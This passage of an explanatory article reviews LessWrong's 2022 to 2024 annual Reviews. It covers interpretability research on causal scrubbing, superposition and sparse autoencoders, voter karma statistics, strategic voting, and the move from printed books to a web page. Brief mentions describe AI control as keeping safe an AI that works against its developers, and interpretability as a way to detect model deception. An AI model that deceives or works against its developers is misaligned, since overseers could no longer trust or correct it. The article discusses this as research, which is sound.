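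Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, called the measure the most reasonable one by a large margin in his prize-winning review, but thought the main contribution was negative results about interpretability. Those results led the team to abandon interpretability a few months later. Redwood became better known for AI control, which aims to make an AI safe to use even if it is trying to work against its developers.

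*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* showed that the test can also pass a false hypothesis when errors cancel out. If the original errors on two inputs are 1 and 3, and scrubbing changes them to 3 and 1, the average is still 2, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score even though the model now behaves differently on both inputs. A high score therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is correct, though a low score is good evidence that it is incomplete.

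### Superposition

Language models are hard to explain partly because a single neuron often seems to respond to several unrelated things. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting their representations overlap.

A layer of two neurons can keep two concepts fully separate by giving each its own neuron. To fit three, say cats, France and rain, it can represent each as a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

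- cats: (1, 0)
- France: (−0.5, 0.87)
- rain: (−0.5, −0.87)

The network can read a concept by multiplying the layer's activity by that concept's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results. The directions aren't perpendicular, so each concept interferes with the readings of the others:

| Concepts present | Layer's activity | Readings for cats, France, rain | With negatives set to zero |
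|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cats and France | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Many networks set negative values to zero, which removes the interference when only one concept is present. Two concepts together each come through at half strength, and three cancel out. The arrangement works well only if concepts rarely appear together. If each concept appears independently in 1% of inputs, two or more appear together in about 0.03% of inputs. That rises to 50% if each concept appears in half of the inputs.

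Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn such arrangements. They trained networks to compress five artificial concepts of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the concepts appeared often, the network kept only the two most important, but when they were rare enough, it stored all five as the points of a pentagon. The change from ignoring a concept to storing it in superposition was abrupt. The researchers also found that networks can do simple calculations, such as taking absolute values, on concepts stored this way.

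They were cautious about extending this to large models. A commenter on the forum pointed out that large models have much more room for concepts, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.03, compared with 0.5 in the example above, so the layer could hold far more than 1,000 concepts with little interference.

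The researchers hoped to list every concept a model uses. With a complete list, developers could look for signs of deception or manipulation, including kinds they hadn't thought to test for. Superposition matters for safety because, if concepts share neurons, nobody can make that list by going through the neurons one at a time.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo superposition. It takes a layer's activity, splits it into many more parts than the layer has neurons, and reconstructs the activity from those parts. Training minimises

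(reconstruction error)² + λ × (total strength of the active parts)

where λ sets the penalty for using many parts at once.

In the two-neuron example, the three directions add up to zero, so the activity for cats alone could also be described as two units of cats plus one each of France and rain. Cats alone has a total strength of 1 and the alternative has 4, so the penalty correctly favours cats alone. It also favours the right description when cats and France appear together, one unit of each, where the simple readings gave only half. But the autoencoder has to estimate these strengths in a single step, and it can't recover anything when all three concepts cancel out.

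Lee Sharkey and colleagues tested the idea in their December 2022 interim report. They built artificial data with known concepts in superposition and found that a simple sparse autoencoder recovered those concepts. They also reported incomplete results on a small language model. One reader questioned whether the artificial data was realistic, because all its concepts had the same scale, and Sharkey became less confident in how the team had generated it.

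Sharkey's self-review, in *Reviews (All Years)*, estimated that the report had probably sped up this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months. Even four months would be a modest effect for a method that became central to the field. Other researchers were close to the same idea. In autumn 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published results from language models, as did a team at Anthropic. In 2024, Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of features from one of its Claude models.

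Both superposition posts finished outside the top fifty, even though the 2023 results were public before the final vote. In the comments on *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, Nanda called "Toy Models" one of the best papers of the year, but not exactly a LessWrong post. It may have lost votes because it was a cross-post. That doesn't explain the low rank of Sharkey's report, which probably interested fewer readers than the arguments ranked above it.

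Sparse autoencoders have since come to look less promising. In March 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team reported that they did worse than linear probes, a much simpler method, at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and made research on them a lower priority. A linear probe learns a single direction from labelled examples, so it works only when researchers already know what they are looking for. The result left open whether sparse autoencoders could find things nobody had thought of.

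Methods for finding features in neural networks can produce plausible-looking explanations even of networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. Researchers therefore can't treat meaningful-looking features as proof that they have found what a model uses. They also need to show that changing the features changes the model's behaviour in the way the explanation predicts.

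## Who voted, and whether AI posts crowded out the rest

Only 333 people voted in the 2022 Review, and the site's most established members cast most of the votes. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* gives cumulative figures for voters above each level of karma. Subtracting each level from the one below it gives separate groups:

| Voter's karma | Voters | Votes cast | Votes per voter |
|---|---|---|---|
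| Below 1 | 26 | 63 | 2.4 |
| 1 to 9 | 9 | 42 | 4.7 |
| 10 to 99 | 53 | 364 | 6.9 |
| 100 to 999 | 124 | 1,737 | 14.0 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 97 | 1,985 | 20.5 |
| 10,000 or more | 24 | 816 | 34.0 |

The 121 voters with at least 1,000 karma made up 36% of the electorate and cast 56% of the votes. Their votes counted triple, so they had about 79% of the total influence if they used weak and strong votes in the same proportions as everyone else. On the same assumption, the top 24 voters had about 23%.

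High-karma users also found it easier to use their whole budget. Even if the 26 voters with the lowest karma had given a 9 to everything they voted on, they would have used an average of about 108 of their 500 points. A commenter on *Are we full of bullshit?*, RobertM's 2025 announcement of the 2024 Review, objected that the size of the budget gave very active users more voting power, since only they were likely to use it all.

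*The LessWrong 2022 Review* promised separate results for users with 1,000 or more karma, but Pace's results post has only one ranking. The announcements of the next two Reviews repeat the promise almost word for word, so it was probably carried over from earlier years. The missing ranking may not have looked very different, because after the 2019 Review the organisers compared the results for different groups of voters and found no major differences in roughly the top ten or the top fifty.

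### The complaint about AI

During the review phase, a commenter asked whether the organisers would rank AI posts separately, and raised the matter again when the final vote opened. The commenter argued that AI had been the main topic since 2022 and that the readership had shifted dramatically towards it, so AI posts could take the top places without being better than the best posts on other subjects. The commenter also argued that a joint ranking would discourage people from writing about anything else, and suggested two lists of 25. They didn't want to bother reviewing non-AI posts if AI posts were going to win by default.

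The commenter also found much of the AI writing too technical to judge. Voters in that position can leave a post at 0, which may be one reason technical research ranked below general arguments about AI risk.

The final ranking partly supports the complaint. AI posts took the first seven places and eight of the top ten. Of the top fifty posts, 28 are clearly about AI systems, AI risk or alignment research, judging by title, or by subject where the title is unclear. "Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things" and "The shard theory of human values" are borderline, and including them makes 30. On that count, the split from eighth to fiftieth place was nearly even, with 23 AI posts and 20 others.

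Everyday voting favoured AI about as much as the Review did. By the same rule, 32 of the fifty 2022 posts with the most karma as of 2025 are about AI. The Review differed mainly at the very top, as only five of the ten posts with the most karma are about AI.

New arrivals can't explain the result. Nobody who joined after ChatGPT came out could vote, and voters with less than 100 karma cast only 9% of the votes. The readership may well have shifted, but the voters who put AI posts first were mostly established members, some of whom had probably become more interested in AI.

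AI's share of the winners seems to have shrunk in later years, which doesn't fit the prediction that AI would take over the joint ranking and drive out other subjects. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (Raemon, 2025) lists 24 posts that are clearly about AI in the top fifty, plus four borderline ones, but AI took only four of the top ten places. Between 16 and 24 of the 2024 winners are about AI, depending on how many philosophical essays that touch on it one includes. These counts can't show what people decided not to write.

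The organisers were sympathetic to the complaint but made no firm promise. During the review phase, one replied that they divided the results in different ways for different purposes and that a single top fifty was still worth having, but that they would probably split the categories if a joint list was putting people off non-AI posts. In January, an organiser wrote that the team would probably separate AI posts from the rest when presenting the top fifty. If about 40 of the fifty were on AI, the team would very likely also list the top 25 non-AI posts, though it didn't want to include posts ranked much below 75th. In the end, only about 30 of the top fifty were on AI.

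### Strategic voting

The same commenter pointed out that a joint ranking gives people an incentive to vote against a whole subject. Someone who reads LessWrong only for AI, or only for everything else, could give +1 to every post they favour and -1 to the rest. On a ballot of 168 posts, this uses 168 of the voter's 500 points and moves every favoured post two units further ahead of every post in the other group. Separate rankings would remove that incentive, because pushing down an AI post wouldn't help a post on another list.

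Negative votes let a voter create a gap between two posts with fewer points. Giving one post two units uses 3 points, but giving it one unit and the other post minus one creates the same gap and uses only 2.

After the results came out, another commenter agreed that voters technically have the most influence when their votes average zero, which in practice means giving many posts a -1. But the commenter thought the advantage was small.

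Giving -1 to every post that would otherwise go unrated does little for a voter with a few strong favourites and much more for one who wants to move a whole category. Suppose someone gives five 9s, five 4s and five 1s, and then gives -1 to the other 153 posts. The ballot uses 433 points, which is within the budget. A post with a 9 is now ahead of the other posts by 10 units instead of 9, while a post with a 1 is ahead by 2 instead of 1, which doubles its lead.

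An organised group of ten people voting this way would have opened a gap of 20 units between the two categories, or 60 if they all had enough karma for triple weight. The average post received about 30 votes, so a gap of that size could easily have reordered the middle of the ranking.

There is little sign that this happened on a large scale. Even if nobody else had voted, the votes cast were enough for at most 29 complete ballots, and nearly all the posts finished with a positive score. The commenter who discussed averaging to zero did vaguely remember people saying they had done it, and thought this would explain why nearly every post had a few negative votes.

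According to *Deeper Reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 Review*, the organisers didn't continuously update the nomination totals that year, to discourage strategic voting. This makes it harder to target close contests, but voters can still try to push down a whole subject without knowing the running totals.

### How the ranking differed from karma

The Review often disagreed with everyday voting. Of the fifty 2022 posts with the most karma, 31 also finished in the Review's top fifty, and some moved a long way:

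| Post | Place by karma | Rank in the Review |
|---|---|---|
| "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" | 1 | 1 |
| "What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like" | 3 | 29 |
| "Simulators" | 4 | 15 |
| "Counter-theses on Sleep" | 9 | 48 |
| "DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments" | 15 | 116 |
| "Staring into the abyss as a core life skill" | 24 (tied) | 8 |
| "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" | 24 (tied) | 2 |
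| "Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects" | 34 | 6 |
| "Sazen" | 41 | 11 |

The karma totals include votes cast after the Review, and the site's promotion of the winners may have raised some of them. The real disagreement at the time could therefore have been larger.

In the comments on the 2024 announcement, one reader proposed an "anti-review" to identify posts that had been widely loved but turned out to be false or badly confused. The reader argued that the existing process looks for good posts and makes no real attempt to prove popular ones wrong. Someone replied that the Review already does this fairly well, because people can find popular posts that are no longer endorsed by comparing posts' karma with their Review results.

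For 2022, that method would have produced some false accusations. Nine of the fifty posts with the most karma, including "What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do" and "Accounting For College Costs", missed the final ballot because nobody had reviewed them. Seven of the nine were about AI, so the review requirement kept popular AI posts off the ballot too. A large drop from karma rank to Review rank is better evidence, since voters could have supported the post, but it doesn't establish that the post was wrong.

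### From printed books to a web page

Some readers were sorry to lose the printed books. One had bought a set, which led people outside the forum to buy their own, and couldn't understand why turning web pages into a book took so long. The team had thought the same before making three sets, which each took hundreds of hours and sometimes more than a thousand.

Much of the work went into details. Images became unreadable when resized, some sentences made sense only with a working hyperlink, and mathematical notation often had to be redone. If the team narrowed a margin to save paper, someone had to recheck about a thousand pages.

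In the comments on the announcement, one team member estimated the cost at $20,000 to $40,000. A colleague's first guess was ten times higher, because losing one person for a month or two would disrupt everyone else's work on a small team. The first team member then accepted that $200,000 might be closer. The team had also tried and failed to hire someone to make the books. It priced them so that a whole print run would roughly break even, but this covered only part of the staff's salaries.

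In February 2024 the team instead launched a web page called "The LeastWrong", with the top fifty posts from every Review so far. The announcement, *New LessWrong review winner UI (“The LeastWrong” section and full-art post pages)*, explained that only a small fraction of the essays' readers had ever seen the books. The page sorts the posts into six collections: Rationality, Optimization, World, Practical, AI Strategy, and Technical AI Safety. The commenter who had asked for separate lists got part of what they wanted, because AI posts fill two collections and don't push other subjects off the first screen. But AI posts still compete with other posts for the same fifty places.

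Each post also received its own artwork. The team had GPT-4 suggest three visual metaphors for each essay and used the image generator Midjourney to draw them. Moderators then chose from about twelve pictures. Some readers found the page beautiful but hard to use because it showed little more than a title and a picture for each post. The team later added short summaries.

The name "LeastWrong" drew more objections. One reader said it implied that voters had judged the posts highly accurate in hindsight, when they also weighed originality, depth and importance heavily and often favoured ideas that would matter a lot if true. Another pointed out that the community didn't have enough people to check every post fully, and that people voted for posts because they had found them important or referred to them often. Others worried that outsiders would find the name arrogant. The team changed it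 to "Best of LessWrong" by popular demand, but kept the old name in the page's web address.

The objection was sound, because reviewers gave even the winning post little scrutiny. "Best of LessWrong" is a fairly accurate name for a vote among members.

### Betting on future winners

The page launched with prediction markets, which let people bet on whether a newer post with more than 100 karma will reach the top fifty of its year's Review. If the market probability is above 50%, the site displays the post's karma in gold. LessWrong's reference page calls the markets an experiment in keeping the Review in people's minds all year. The team hoped that accurate forecasts would let authors benefit long before the vote from having written something durable.

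One play-money market, on whether "Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024" would make the top fifty, opened at 14% and later stood at 24%. It paid out in full only if the post did. Someone who bought at 14% but thought the true chance was 24% would expect to gain 10 units of play money for every 100 of possible payout.

These markets forecast which posts voters will like, not whether the posts are right. They may also influence the vote a little, since gold karma can attract readers to a post and make them more likely to remember it a year later.

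### The 2023 and 2024 Reviews

The 2023 Review made larger changes. It replaced the triple weight for users with 1,000 karma, which Raemon called an arbitrary cliff that gave them more power than intended and too little to people with a much longer record of good judgement. The new system multiplied each person's votes by the strength of their "strong vote", the more powerful of LessWrong's two everyday votes, which grows with karma. Each increase takes about twice as much karma as the last. Users reach a multiplier of about 6 fairly quickly, most long-term members have 8 or 9, and a few have as much as 14. The change probably gave long-standing members a bigger advantage over newcomers than before.

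The published results still show each vote before multiplication, because the multiplied figures could reveal who cast it. Readers therefore can't reproduce the weighted ranking from the published votes.

*The 2023 LessWrong Review* also made it easier to nominate writing from elsewhere. Members could enter the address of a paper or blog post and the site would import it, but they had to write a short review explaining why it mattered. Raemon wanted the Review to consider AI safety research as a whole, including the large part that never appears on the forum.

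Turnout rose to 408 in the 2023 Review and fell to 363 in the next. The organisers had asked everyone to vote on at least six posts; 161 people did so the first year and 135 the second. Most voters in both years therefore judged five or fewer of the around 200 posts.

The 2024 Review kept the same procedure and weighting. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took first place and had six posts in the top fifty, according to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*. RobertM, who announced the Review, described himself as one of the more sceptical members of the team and wrote that the team argued every year about whether the Review was worth the time. He thought it was, because most questions on LessWrong can't be settled by experiment or proof, and the forum's members need some way to find out whether the ideas they were excited about still make sense.

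One commenter noticed that the rules discourage criticism. A negative review counts towards the review requirement for the final vote just as a positive one does, so a person who thinks an unreviewed post is bad can keep it out by staying silent. The commenter suggested not counting critical reviews. An organiser acknowledged the related problem that any review also puts the post back on the front page, where people who liked it are more likely to see it and vote for it.
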